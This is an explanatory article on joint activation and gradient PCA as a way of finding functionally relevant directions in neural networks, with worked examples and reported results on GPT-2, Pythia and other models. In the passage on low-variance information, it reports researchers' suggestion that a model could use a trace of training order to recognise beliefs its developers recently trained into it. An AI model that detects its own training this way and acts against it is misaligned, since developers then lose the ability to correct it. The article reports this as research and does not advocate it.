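# Joint activation and gradient PCA for finding functionally relevant directions in neural networks

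## Activations, gradients and principal component analysis

Joint activation and gradient principal component analysis (joint PCA) is a method for finding which parts of a neural network's internal state matter to what the network computes. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Ordinary PCA finds the patterns in the network's internal state that vary most across inputs. Joint PCA also measures how much later computation changes when each pattern changes, and it ranks the patterns by the two measurements together.

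The name comes from a post of 8 January 2025 by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Lucius Bushnaq and his co-authors argued that researchers who study each layer's activations in isolation tend to find structure in the data rather than structure the network computes with. They listed "joint activation/gradient PCAs" among the existing methods that draw on more of the network than one layer's activations. In the comments, one of them linked a reader to an earlier attempt to combine the two kinds of PCA. No name for the method has become standard. In interpretability, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) applied the idea layer by layer under the name in their title, *The Local Interaction Basis*. Control engineers have long used a close relative called balanced truncation, and researchers who compress networks use similar constructions under still other names.

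### Activation vectors and directions

A network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list it produces for a single input is that layer's activation vector, a. A language model has one activation vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). An activation vector with d entries is a point in a d-dimensional activation space, and a dataset produces a cloud of such points.

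In many layers, each entry of the activation vector belongs to one neuron, so a natural first step is to ask what makes each neuron active. This sometimes works. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line lengths and brackets. Often, though, a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. Under the survey's definition, the neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and intervening on it must change the behaviour associated with each. A researcher who labels such a neuron with only one concept will misread it whenever the other is present.

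Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions in activation space. A direction is a vector v that assigns a weight to each of a layer's coordinates, and its value on a given input is the weighted sum vᵀa. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, so vᵀa measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of v to the activations pushes the network's behaviour towards it. The evidence is good but partial. Linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, and researchers have steered models by adding single directions, but others have found representations that no single direction describes well. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

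A layer may represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition and is possible when only a few features are active at once. Alternatively, it may represent no more features than it has dimensions, with none of them aligned with individual neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues built their method to test this second, simpler possibility. Any PCA-based method relies on a similar assumption, since it returns at most d directions for a layer with d coordinates.

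### The residual stream

Most work on language models concerns transformers, the architecture behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. A standard transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on:

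h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the initial token embeddings and everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a shared channel that the network's components read from and write to. It is a convenient place to apply PCA because, in a standard transformer, anything an earlier layer contributes to a later one has to pass through it.

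The case for studying directions rather than individual coordinates is strongest in the residual stream. Inside an MLP block, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the individual axes matter to the computation. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate all its coordinates, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and leave the network's behaviour essentially the same. In theory, then, any single coordinate of the residual stream should be no more meaningful than a random direction.

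In practice that prediction fails, because individual coordinates do stand out in trained transformers. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* rules out layer normalisation and the finite precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and tentatively attributes the effect to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. If this is right, the special coordinates are a by-product of training, and the fact that they stand out is a poor reason to treat them as the network's units of meaning.

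### Principal component analysis

Karl Pearson introduced PCA in 1901 and Harold Hotelling developed it in 1933. In an early application to neural networks, Jeffrey Elman used it in 1991 to follow the internal states of a small recurrent network as it processed sentences word by word.

The procedure begins with activation vectors a₁, …, aₙ from n inputs. One computes their mean ā and subtracts it from each, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. This is centring. The activation covariance is then

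S = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(aᵢ − ā)ᵀ.

Each term in the sum is a d × d matrix, the outer product of a centred vector with itself. S is the average of these matrices over the examples, as Feucht explains in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*. The diagonal entries of S are the variances of the coordinates, and the off-diagonal entries are the covariances between pairs of coordinates. The variance along any unit vector v is vᵀSv.

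PCA finds the eigenvectors of S, the covariance matrix of the activations. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance, and the eigenvalue is that variance. Each later eigenvector, up to the d-th, is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Projecting the centred activations onto the top k eigenvectors reconstructs them with the smallest squared error that any k directions can achieve.

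A layer with three neurons is enough to show this. Suppose four inputs produce the activation vectors (6, 5, 5), (5, 6, 5), (2, 3, 5) and (3, 2, 5). Their mean is (4, 4, 5), and the centred vectors are (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (−2, −1, 0) and (−1, −2, 0). The covariance matrix is

S = [2.5, 2, 0; 2, 2.5, 0; 0, 0, 0],

with semicolons between its rows. Its leading eigenvector is (1, 1, 0)/√2, along which both active neurons rise and fall together, with variance 4.5. The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2, the difference between those neurons, has variance 0.5. The third neuron never moves and has variance zero. PCA therefore assigns 90% of the variance to the first direction, and an analyst who wanted a one-number summary of this layer would keep that direction and drop the others.

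### Gradients and the Jacobian

S does not depend on what the network does next with the activations. To account for that, one chooses a target F, a quantity the network later computes from them, such as the next layer's features, the logits (the scores a language model assigns to each possible next token) or the loss (the measure of error used in training).

When F is a single number, its gradient is the list of slopes ∂F/∂aⱼ, one for each activation coordinate. Each slope is the rate at which F changes as that coordinate changes and the others stay fixed. The slope along a direction v is the sum of these slopes weighted by v's coordinates. If the target in the three-neuron example is F = a₁ − a₂ + 10a₃, the gradient is (1, −1, 10), so F rises ten times as fast with the third neuron as with the first.

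Most targets have many components. The Jacobian J then collects all the slopes in one matrix with entries Jᵢⱼ = ∂Fᵢ/∂aⱼ, so that each row is the gradient of one component. It predicts the effect of a small step of size ε along v:

F(a + εv) ≈ F(a) + εJv.

The approximation is local, and J generally differs from input to input. For example, an MLP block outputs W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors, and σ is the nonlinear function. If σ is the common ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero, the block's Jacobian is W₂DW₁. D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that the input switches on and a 0 for each of the others, so the Jacobian generally changes when a different input switches on different neurons.

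Backpropagation computes these slopes. The software runs the network forwards on an input, stores the intermediate values, and then works backwards from the target using the chain rule. The slope of F with respect to a layer's input is the slope with respect to its output multiplied by the layer's Jacobian. For the ReLU block, the software multiplies the gradient at the output by W₂, sets the entries for inactive neurons to zero, and multiplies the result by W₁, so it never has to write out the full matrix W₂DW₁. Training uses the same algorithm to find slopes with respect to the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the slopes with respect to the activations matter.

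One backward pass gives the gradient of one number with respect to every activation in the network, which can save a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues describe edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of every connection between a network's components from two forward passes and one backward pass. An older method, automatic circuit discovery, needs a separate forward pass for each connection it tests. A full Jacobian takes more computation than a single gradient, because the basic procedure needs a separate backward pass for each component of the target.

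### Functionally relevant directions

A direction is functionally relevant when the activations vary along it across the data and this variation changes the target.

Activations can vary along a direction that has no effect on the output, and the output can be sensitive to a direction along which activations do not vary. The three-neuron layer has an example of each. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries 90% of the variance, but F does not change along it because the effects of equal rises in the first two neurons cancel. F is most sensitive to the third neuron, but that neuron stays at 5 on every input, so it never changes F. Over the four inputs F takes the values 51, 49, 49 and 51, and all of that change comes from (1, −1, 0)/√2, which has a tenth of the variance and a modest slope. Ranking directions by variance alone would put it behind (1, 1, 0)/√2, and following the gradient alone would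 lead mainly to the third neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues first discard directions with almost no variance, then those that vary but have no influence on later layers.

The same two failures occur in activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations on one input with values from another input and measures how the output changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls a direction causally disconnected if it varies but does not affect the output, and dormant if it could affect the output but does not vary. For a simple linear readout, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the effect of patching along a direction v as (wᵀv)(vᵀΔ), where w holds the output's sensitivities and Δ is the difference between the two inputs' activations. The effect is therefore zero if the output is not sensitive to changes along v or if the two inputs' activations do not differ along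 v.

The product can also be misleading. The 2023 paper describes a network with three hidden units: one disconnected, one dormant, and one that carries the computation. Patching along the direction halfway between the disconnected and dormant units changes the output exactly as much as patching the working unit does. The patch takes variation from the disconnected unit and writes part of it into the dormant unit, which the network itself never writes to. The same problem occurs in a transformer, where patching along one such direction in an MLP block reduced the logit difference (the gap between the scores of two candidate answers) by 46.7%, while patching the whole block increased it by 8%.

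So the target has to respond to the particular changes in activation that the data produce. Checking separately that a direction has some variance and that the target has some slope along it does not establish this. Even when the condition holds, the choice of direction is not fully settled. In the same three-unit network, rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the misleading direction the working one, and makes one of the other two axes disconnected and the other dormant.

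## What PCA on activations alone keeps and what it misses

PCA comes with a guarantee, but it concerns only the activations. Suppose an analyst keeps k perpendicular unit directions, writes them as the columns of a matrix V, and rebuilds each activation vector from them as â = ā + VVᵀ(a − ā). The mean squared reconstruction error, the average of ‖a − â‖² over the data, equals

tr(S) − tr(VᵀSV),

where tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the total variance of the activations and the second is the variance along the directions kept. To make the error small, one therefore has to keep as much variance as possible, and the top k eigenvectors of S do exactly that. The error left over is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. By the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, no other reconstruction from k directions does better.

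The theorem concerns distances in activation space, measured in the units of the layer's coordinates, and does not involve the target F. If the reconstruction is off by a small amount δ = a − â, the target moves by about Jδ, so the squared output error is about ‖Jδ‖². If F is equally sensitive to every direction, this is a constant times ‖δ‖², and the k directions that are best for the activations are also best for the output. In general, ‖δ‖² times the squared slope along the steepest direction is only an upper bound on the squared output error, and it can be very loose. Dropping a direction with variance 100 and slope zero adds no output error, while dropping one with variance 0.01 and slope 100 adds a squared error of 100. In the three-neuron layer, keeping only the first component leaves an activation error of only 0.5 out of a total variance of 5, but F becomes 50 on all four inputs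 instead of alternating between 51 and 49.

### A network that computes x²

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 Apollo Research post by Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, gives a simple example of this failure. An MLP approximates x² by passing a single number x to ten ReLU neurons and taking a weighted sum of their activations. The hidden layer has ten dimensions, but the output depends only on the activations' component along w, the direction formed by the output weights. Changing the activations along any of the nine directions perpendicular to w leaves the output unchanged. Chughtai and Bushnaq predict that PCA, or any other decomposition of the hidden activations, will return a set of directions that probably doesn't include w.

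In a version with four neurons, let the activations be ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1), with output weights w = (1, 1, 2, 2). For x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the activation vectors are (0, 2, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 1, 0), and the outputs are the squares 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The first principal component points along (1, −1, 0.41, −0.41) and holds 73% of the variance. Its value rises with x, so it separates negative inputs from positive ones, but x² doesn't depend on the sign of x. The component is exactly perpendicular to w, so keeping only this component would give an output of 2, the mean, for every x.

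PCA's second component does better. It points along (1, 1, 0.62, 0.62), holds 24% of the variance and accounts for 98% of the variation in the output. It still differs from w (the cosine between them is 0.85), and nothing in the activations shows that it matters more than the first component.

Readers of the post tried the original example and found that two components dominated. One commenter explained that in a network without biases, every positive x produces a multiple of one fixed vector and every negative x a multiple of another. The activations therefore lie on two rays, and PCA recovers the plane that contains them. That plane reflects how the input weights spread x over the neurons and does not depend on the output weights.

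The same commenter pointed out that the gradients identify w directly. Since the output is wᵀa, its gradient with respect to the activations is w on every input. If the target is the squared error instead, the gradient is 2(wᵀa − x²)w, which varies in length with the input but always lies along w. PCA on the gradients therefore returns only w.

PCA can work without gradients in this network if the activations are first multiplied by the output weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq acknowledged this but gave a larger example, an MLP whose 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons, and write the results into a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. Each function occupies a ten-dimensional subspace in which perhaps one direction matters, and the subspaces overlap. Projecting through the output weights would remove at least 30,000 dimensions that cannot affect the residual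 stream, but the 80,000 results would still be packed into the other 10,000. No PCA-based method, including joint PCA, could return that many directions. Chughtai and Bushnaq doubted that any public technique, in its basic form, could handle all of their counterexamples.

The projection trick also needs a single output matrix to project through, which doesn't exist in the middle of a transformer. Every later attention and MLP block reads the residual stream with its own weights, usually after a normalisation step, and then applies a nonlinear function. Stacked together, these weight matrices would have far more rows than the stream has coordinates, so there will rarely be a direction that none of them reads. Gradients measure how much each direction affects the target after passing through these blocks.

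In the comments, a reader raised a different objection, using the example of a layer that represents blue and red squares and circles. Later layers use colour and shape separately, but a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time) would tend to learn one feature for each of the four combinations. The reader argued that one could in principle notice that the space splits into colour and shape without looking at any later layer. The reply agreed, but said that one still wouldn't know whether the network computes with the two parts or with the four combinations. Both sides agreed that the post contains no conclusive argument, which is why its title includes the word "may".

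### Truncating GPT-2

The x² network is built to make PCA fail, and PCA might work better on a trained language model. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) tested this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, 12 blocks and a 768-dimensional residual stream. After the third block, two directions held 90% of the variance. Salfati projected the residual stream onto its top principal components in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss. A perplexity of 47 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens.

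| Dimensions kept | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

With 256 dimensions the projection discards about a thousandth of the variance, and perplexity triples.

The evaluation used only 16 text samples, and Salfati recommends at least 1,000 for reliable perplexity figures. A 73-fold increase is too large to be sampling noise, but the exact values are rough. The projections also covered several blocks, and Salfati found elsewhere in the paper that errors accumulate when several consecutive blocks are altered, because each block then receives inputs unlike its usual ones. Projecting at a single layer would probably do less damage.

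A second test, on the larger model Mistral 7B, compared the top 128 principal components in the middle of the network with the 128 directions whose values correlate best with the final block's output. The two sets overlapped by only 4%. If overlap here means the average squared cosine between the two subspaces, two random sets of that size would overlap by about 3%, so PCA did hardly better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PCA, though, because the second set came from canonical correlation analysis, which largely ignores how much the activations vary along each direction. There was little reason to expect the two sets to agree.

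Salfati explains the results by proposing that a direction's importance is its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, and that PCA measures only the variance. Joint PCA is based on the same idea. To measure sensitivity, Salfati added random noise along each principal component, with a standard deviation equal to 1% of the activation vector's length, and recorded the change in the log-probability of the next token. Averaged over tokens, the sensitivity was about the same for all 768 components. Salfati concluded that importance must be spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard.

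If sensitivity is uniform across directions, multiplying variance by it changes neither PCA's ranking nor each direction's share of the total. On these figures, the top eight directions would hold about 95% of the importance, so keeping only those eight should have done little harm.

The measurements may still be right. Adding 1% noise tests the slope near the current activations, while truncation removes a component entirely, and a nonlinear network can react differently to the two. Averaging over tokens can also hide a direction that matters a lot for only a few of them. And equal sensitivity along the principal components does not imply equal sensitivity in all directions. For example, the target F = a₁ + a₂ has a slope of 1 along each axis, but √2 along (1, 1)/√2 and zero along (1, −1)/√2. There is some evidence that language models are uneven in this way. *Activation plateaus & sensitive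 directions in GPT2*, an interim research report, cites a 2024 observation by Lindsey at Anthropic that models are more sensitive to changes along sparse autoencoder features than in random directions. If each principal component mixes many such features, the components could have similar average sensitivities even though the features' sensitivities differ widely.

### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much activation variance lies along the first principal component in ten language models. In Pythia-160M, which they followed layer by layer, the first component held 5% of the variance in the token embeddings, 21% after layer 1 and 59% after layer 2. It held between 90.8% and 93.3% from layer 3 to layer 7, and had fallen to 45% by layer 10. In copies of the network with random, untrained weights, the figure never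 went much above 5%, so this concentration comes from training.

Delisle and Tan attribute it to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Drawing on earlier work, they explain that the early MLP blocks write these values into the residual stream to create attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention largely regardless of what they are. The values can be nearly the same whatever the text. The few tokens with massive activations then lie far from all the others, so the direction of greatest variance runs between the two groups.

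In some models, the first token of each text accounts for most of the first component's share of the variance. When Delisle and Tan left out that token and recomputed the PCA, the share fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. But it fell only from 92% to 88% in Pythia-160M and stayed above 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so excluding the first token does not always remove the dominant component.

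These figures suggest that Salfati's "95% of variance" in the GPT-2 truncation probably comes mostly from the first token of each passage. Variation among the other tokens contributes little to the total, so a projection onto eight directions could discard most of it and still keep a high percentage. Perplexity would then rise sharply even if the model were equally sensitive to every direction. But this can't fully explain the result. If about 3% of the variance lies outside the first component, a projection that keeps 99.9% of the total keeps roughly 97% of that remainder, yet perplexity still tripled at that level. Either some low-variance directions matter far more than their size suggests, or the damage compounded over the projected blocks. The published numbers are not enough to tell which.

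GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B both depend on the first component. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value with its average over all tokens, GPT-2's loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73, and Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 2.58 to 8.44, enough to ruin that model. When they used the average for each token position instead, GPT-2's loss returned to 3.93. GPT-2 evidently depends on the component having a particular value at each position, and that value need not vary with the text. Classifiers trained on GPT-2's activations to recognise things like the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story averaged 80% accuracy both with and without the first component, and 38% with that component alone.

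So the direction with by far the most variance can be indispensable to the network and still be almost useless for understanding what the network is doing with a given sentence. Joint PCA can have the same problem, because the direction's variance is so large that it would drop down the ranking only if the target's sensitivity to it were correspondingly small.

A dominant component also distorts any score based on the percentage of variance explained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, sparse autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first component. The first component's share of the variance also depends on where the activations are measured. In Pythia-160M, it is 64% after the last layer but only 6% after the following normalisation step, which rescales each token's vector before the model computes its logits.

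### Information in low-variance directions

In the x² network, the top principal component is a direction the output does not use, and the same is true in a small network trained on modular addition. PCA can also rank a direction that carries real information near the bottom. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found an example while studying whether language models retain a trace of when they learned something. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. Each person appeared under a made-up alias, so the model could not draw on what it already knew about them.

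A linear classifier trained on the model's activations could then distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, when tested on people not used to train it. After a further 30 passes through all six sets shuffled together, accuracy was still about 63%, against 50% for guessing.

In a version with two training stages, the researchers ran PCA on the activations at the layer and token where they did most of their analysis. The first component explained less than 7% of the variance and the first ten together less than 30%, so no single direction dominated the way a massive activation can. The earlier and later groups overlapped completely when plotted on the first two components. In the six-stage version, a plane fitted to the average activations of the six groups captured 1.13% of the overall variance. Someone who looked only at the leading components would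 have had no reason to suspect that the activations contained information about training order.

Whether PCA's low ranking of this information is a problem depends on what the analyst wants to know. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the model to report which of two stages an alias came from, and it reached 80% accuracy on aliases it had not seen during that fine-tuning. The information is therefore available to the model's own computations. They do not claim that the model uses it in normal operation, and if it doesn't, a method that scores directions by their effect on ordinary next-token predictions might also rank this one low. That ranking would be correct for an analyst studying what the model currently uses, but it would do little to reassure someone worried about what the model could learn to do. The researchers suggest that a model might use such a signal to recognise beliefs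 that developers had recently trained into it.

### Evidence in PCA's favour

Still, variance is often a fair guide to importance. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared principal components with individual neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They removed the highest-variance components one by one, did the same with the highest-variance neurons, and measured how far accuracy fell on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In most layers, removing components reduced accuracy more than removing neurons did. In the first fully connected layer, it took 42 components to account for 80% of the variance, compared with 2,782 neurons.

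Dey and colleagues also tested whether people could make sense of the components. They showed 22 participants two rows of images for each component or neuron. One row was ordered from low values to high and the other was shuffled. Participants had to pick the row with a coherent progression, and on average they did better with components than with neurons in every layer.

The variance comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the theorem guarantees that the top k components hold at least as much variance as any k neurons. Only the size of the gap is informative. The result of the removal experiment was not guaranteed, and it is good evidence that AlexNet relies on its high-variance directions. But removing 42 components takes out much more of the activations than removing 42 neurons does, and one would expect more damage from that alone unless the network were nearly insensitive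 to the leading components. The experiment therefore supports PCA as an alternative to studying neurons one by one. It did not include a ranking that used gradients, so it does not show whether such a ranking would have placed the important directions higher.

AlexNet may also be an easy case, because it has no attention and therefore no attention sinks, and its leading components are more likely to reflect what is in the picture. PCA's record on language models is mixed. Barez and colleagues report that in a recent benchmark it was worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at both detecting concepts and steering the model's behaviour. It has beaten sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating where a model represents a given variable, though it still generally does worse than simple methods that learn from labelled examples. Barez and colleagues attribute some of PCA's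 weaknesses to its reliance on variance, which misses information that matters only in certain contexts, and some to the requirement that principal components be perpendicular, when the features a network uses may be correlated or partly overlap.

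## Measuring how strongly the output responds to each direction

Finding the directions that later computation responds to requires both the activation covariance S and the gradient covariance M, which is built from Jacobians.

### Building the gradient covariance

The calculation starts with a choice of target F. One then runs the network on n inputs and, for each input i, computes the Jacobian Jᵢ of the target with respect to the layer's activations. The product JᵢᵀJᵢ is a d × d matrix however many components the target has. Averaging these products gives

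M = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀJᵢ.

A small step of size ε along a unit vector v changes the target on input i by about εJᵢv. The squared length of that change is ε²vᵀJᵢᵀJᵢv, and its average over the inputs is ε²vᵀMv. So vᵀMv is the target's mean squared slope along v, just as vᵀSv is the activations' variance along v.

In the three-neuron layer from the first section, the target F = a₁ − a₂ + 10a₃ has the gradient (1, −1, 10) on every input, so

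M = [1, −1, 10; −1, 1, −10; 10, −10, 100].

The mean squared slope is 100 along the third neuron, 2 along (1, −1, 0)/√2, and 0 along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The leading eigenvector of M is the gradient scaled to length one, and its eigenvalue is 102. The other two eigenvalues are zero because a linear target responds to only one direction.

With a nonlinear target, the gradient changes from input to input, and M usually has more than one nonzero eigenvalue. For the ReLU block described earlier, the Jacobian is Jᵢ = W₂DᵢW₁, where Dᵢ records which neurons are on for input i. Averaging JᵢᵀJᵢ over the inputs gives M = W₁ᵀKW₁. The entry of K for neurons j and k is the dot product of their output weights, multiplied by the fraction of inputs on which both neurons are on. A neuron that is off for every input contributes nothing to M, even if its weights are large.

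### Why M averages squares

Suppose the target is F = a²/2, where a has mean 0 and variance 100. The slope at any point is a, so the mean slope is 0, while the mean squared slope is 100. Someone who averaged the raw slopes would conclude that F does not depend on a, even though the slope typically has a magnitude of around 10.

This kind of cancellation is common when the target is the loss. Many layers add a trainable constant vector b to their activations. Changing b shifts the activations by the same amount on every input, so the gradient of the average loss with respect to b equals the average gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. Training pushes this gradient towards zero, so in a well-trained network it will be close to zero even if every prediction depends heavily on the layer.

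For a related reason, we centre the activations but not the gradients. An activation that never changes carries no information about the input, but a constant, nonzero gradient still means that the target depends on the activation. In the three-neuron example all the gradients are equal, so subtracting their mean would leave a matrix of zeros, and the target would appear to depend on nothing.

A drawback of squaring is that it gives large slopes extra weight. A direction with a slope of 100 on one input in a hundred, and zero on the rest, has a mean squared slope of 100, the same as a direction with a slope of 10 on every input. A strong effect on a few tokens can therefore look the same in M as a moderate effect on all of them, and language models probably have plenty of both.

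### PCA on the gradients alone

The eigenvectors of M rank directions by sensitivity, without considering variance. Engineers use this ranking to simplify simulations that have too many input parameters to explore. In *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013) computed the gradient of a simulation's output at randomly chosen inputs, formed M, and kept the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which span the active subspace. They then fitted a fast approximation to the simulation that used only the few variables in that subspace.

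The simplest example is the function exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂). Its gradient is always a multiple of (0.7, 0.3), so the gradient at any one point is enough to find the only direction that matters. The function is flat along the perpendicular direction, (−0.3, 0.7). Scoring x₁ and x₂ separately would show that both matter, but not that the function depends only on the single combination 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂.

Gradients can reveal such structure from far fewer samples than output values can. *Model reduction for nonlinear systems by balanced truncation of state and gradient covariance* (Otto, Padovan and Rowley, 2022) considers a linear target that depends on only r combinations of n coordinates. It shows that r randomly chosen gradient samples almost always identify the right subspace, while output values at fewer than n points leave infinitely many candidates. If a linear target used five directions in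 a residual stream with 768 coordinates, finding them would take five backward passes instead of 768 evaluations of the output.

In machine learning, the same matrix is called the average gradient outer product. Let W be the weight matrix of a layer in a fully connected network. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) conjectured that training makes WᵀW proportional to M, measured at the layer's input. They trained networks on 121 classification tasks and found that the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85.

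Some of that agreement is automatic because, by the chain rule, every gradient at the layer's input passes through W, so M always has the form WᵀKW for some matrix K. Under the conjecture, K makes little difference to the overall pattern. If the conjecture held in language models, one could estimate sensitivity from the weights without computing gradients. However, the experiments covered only fully connected networks, where a single weight matrix multiplies each layer's activations.

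A test on photographs gives better evidence of whether M finds what a network uses. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to recognise whether a person was wearing lipstick, and it reached 91% accuracy. The diagonal of M, which holds the mean squared slope for each pixel, was largest around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one individual lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, while replacing the eye region lowered it by 27. The two regions may have differed in size, but the gap is wide, and few people would have guessed that the network relied mainly on the eyes to detect lipstick.

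### Choosing the target

M measures the sensitivity of a particular target, and a direction that scores high for one target can score zero for another. The table compares four common targets. The last column gives the number of backward passes the basic procedure needs at a single output position.

| Target | Question it answers | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Next layer's features | What does the next step of the computation respond to? | One per feature |
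| Logits | What can change the scores of possible next tokens? | One per token in the vocabulary |
| Loss | What affects how well the model predicts this text? | One |
| Difference between two logits | What makes the model prefer one answer to another? | One |

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) uses the next layer's features as its target, but the next layer may respond to a direction whose effects disappear before the output. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried the final layer as the target, on a small transformer trained to do modular addition and on TinyStories-1M, a small language model trained on children's stories. The results were similar. In one addition network, they could preserve accuracy with 131 connections between features in the attention block and 82 in the MLP block when they used the final layer, compared with 133 and 82 when they used the next layer. That network has only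 one transformer block, so its next and final layers are never far apart and a large difference would have been surprising. The comparison on TinyStories-1M, which has eight blocks, is more informative. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the next layer because it takes less computation.

Logits cover every token the model might predict, but a plain sum of squares weights them all equally. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, thousands have almost no chance of coming next, and changes in their logits count as much as changes in the most likely token's logit. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the predicted probabilities, yet M would count it as a response.

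We can correct for this by changing how M measures the size of an output change. *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* (Zahm, Constantine and colleagues, 2018) replaces JᵀJ with JᵀRJ, where R is a matrix of weights on the outputs, and shows that the choice of R affects which directions the method finds. For a language model, a natural choice on each input is R = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities. Then vᵀMv measures how much a small step along v changes the predicted distribution. A uniform shift in the logits does not affect this measure, and changes in the logits of very unlikely tokens have little effect on it.

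Differentiating the loss takes much less compute, but its gradient is nearly zero when the model is confident and correct. If the model assigns probability p to the correct token, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. The squared slope is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0001 when p is 0.99. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds almost nothing to M, even if the model needed the layer to predict it. If the x² network from the previous section fitted its data perfectly, M computed from the squared error would be zero. The loss is therefore probably a poor choice for finding what the model relies on when it succeeds.

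The difference between two logits is a good target for studying one behaviour. If a sentence could end with either of two names, for example, the difference between their logits tracks the choice between them, and anything that raises both equally cancels out. How useful the resulting M is depends on the inputs. On ordinary text where neither name is a plausible continuation, the difference still has gradients, but they have little to do with that choice.

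The target can also come from outside the model. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) extracted concept directions from language models using the average gradient outer product of a separate predictor. They trained this predictor to recognise from a layer's activations whether a prompt involves a given concept. The predictor is a recursive feature machine, which alternates between fitting the data and reweighting its inputs according to its own M. For the concept "conspiracy theorist", the training data were 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that were not (MIT News, *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*).

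Those gradients identify directions that tell an outside predictor whether the concept is present, but they do not pass through the model's later layers, and a model can contain such information without using it. To show that the model responds to these directions, the researchers separately add them to the activations and watch the output change. The work appeared in *Science* on 19 February 2026, and UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that it covered 512 concepts and that finding and steering one took under a minute on a single graphics processor. These results are strong evidence that readable directions can often be used for steering too, but they do not show that these directions have the greatest effect on the model, because the method never compares directions by their effect.

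### The cost in a transformer

In a transformer, attention lets a token's activations influence the output at every later position. The Jacobian therefore has a block of slopes for each pair of positions, about T² blocks for a passage of T tokens, and M adds up the squares from all of them. One backward pass gives the slopes of one output feature at one position with respect to the activations at all positions, so the exact calculation needs one pass for every feature at every position. For a passage of 1,024 tokens and a target with 768 features, that is 786,432 backward passes.

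Bushnaq and colleagues reduced the number of backward passes with a random-sign estimator. For each passage, they drew a random sign, +1 or −1, for every output position, multiplied the feature's value at that position by the sign, and added up the results. A single backward pass from this total gives a signed sum of slopes, and they used the square of that sum in place of the sum of the squared slopes.

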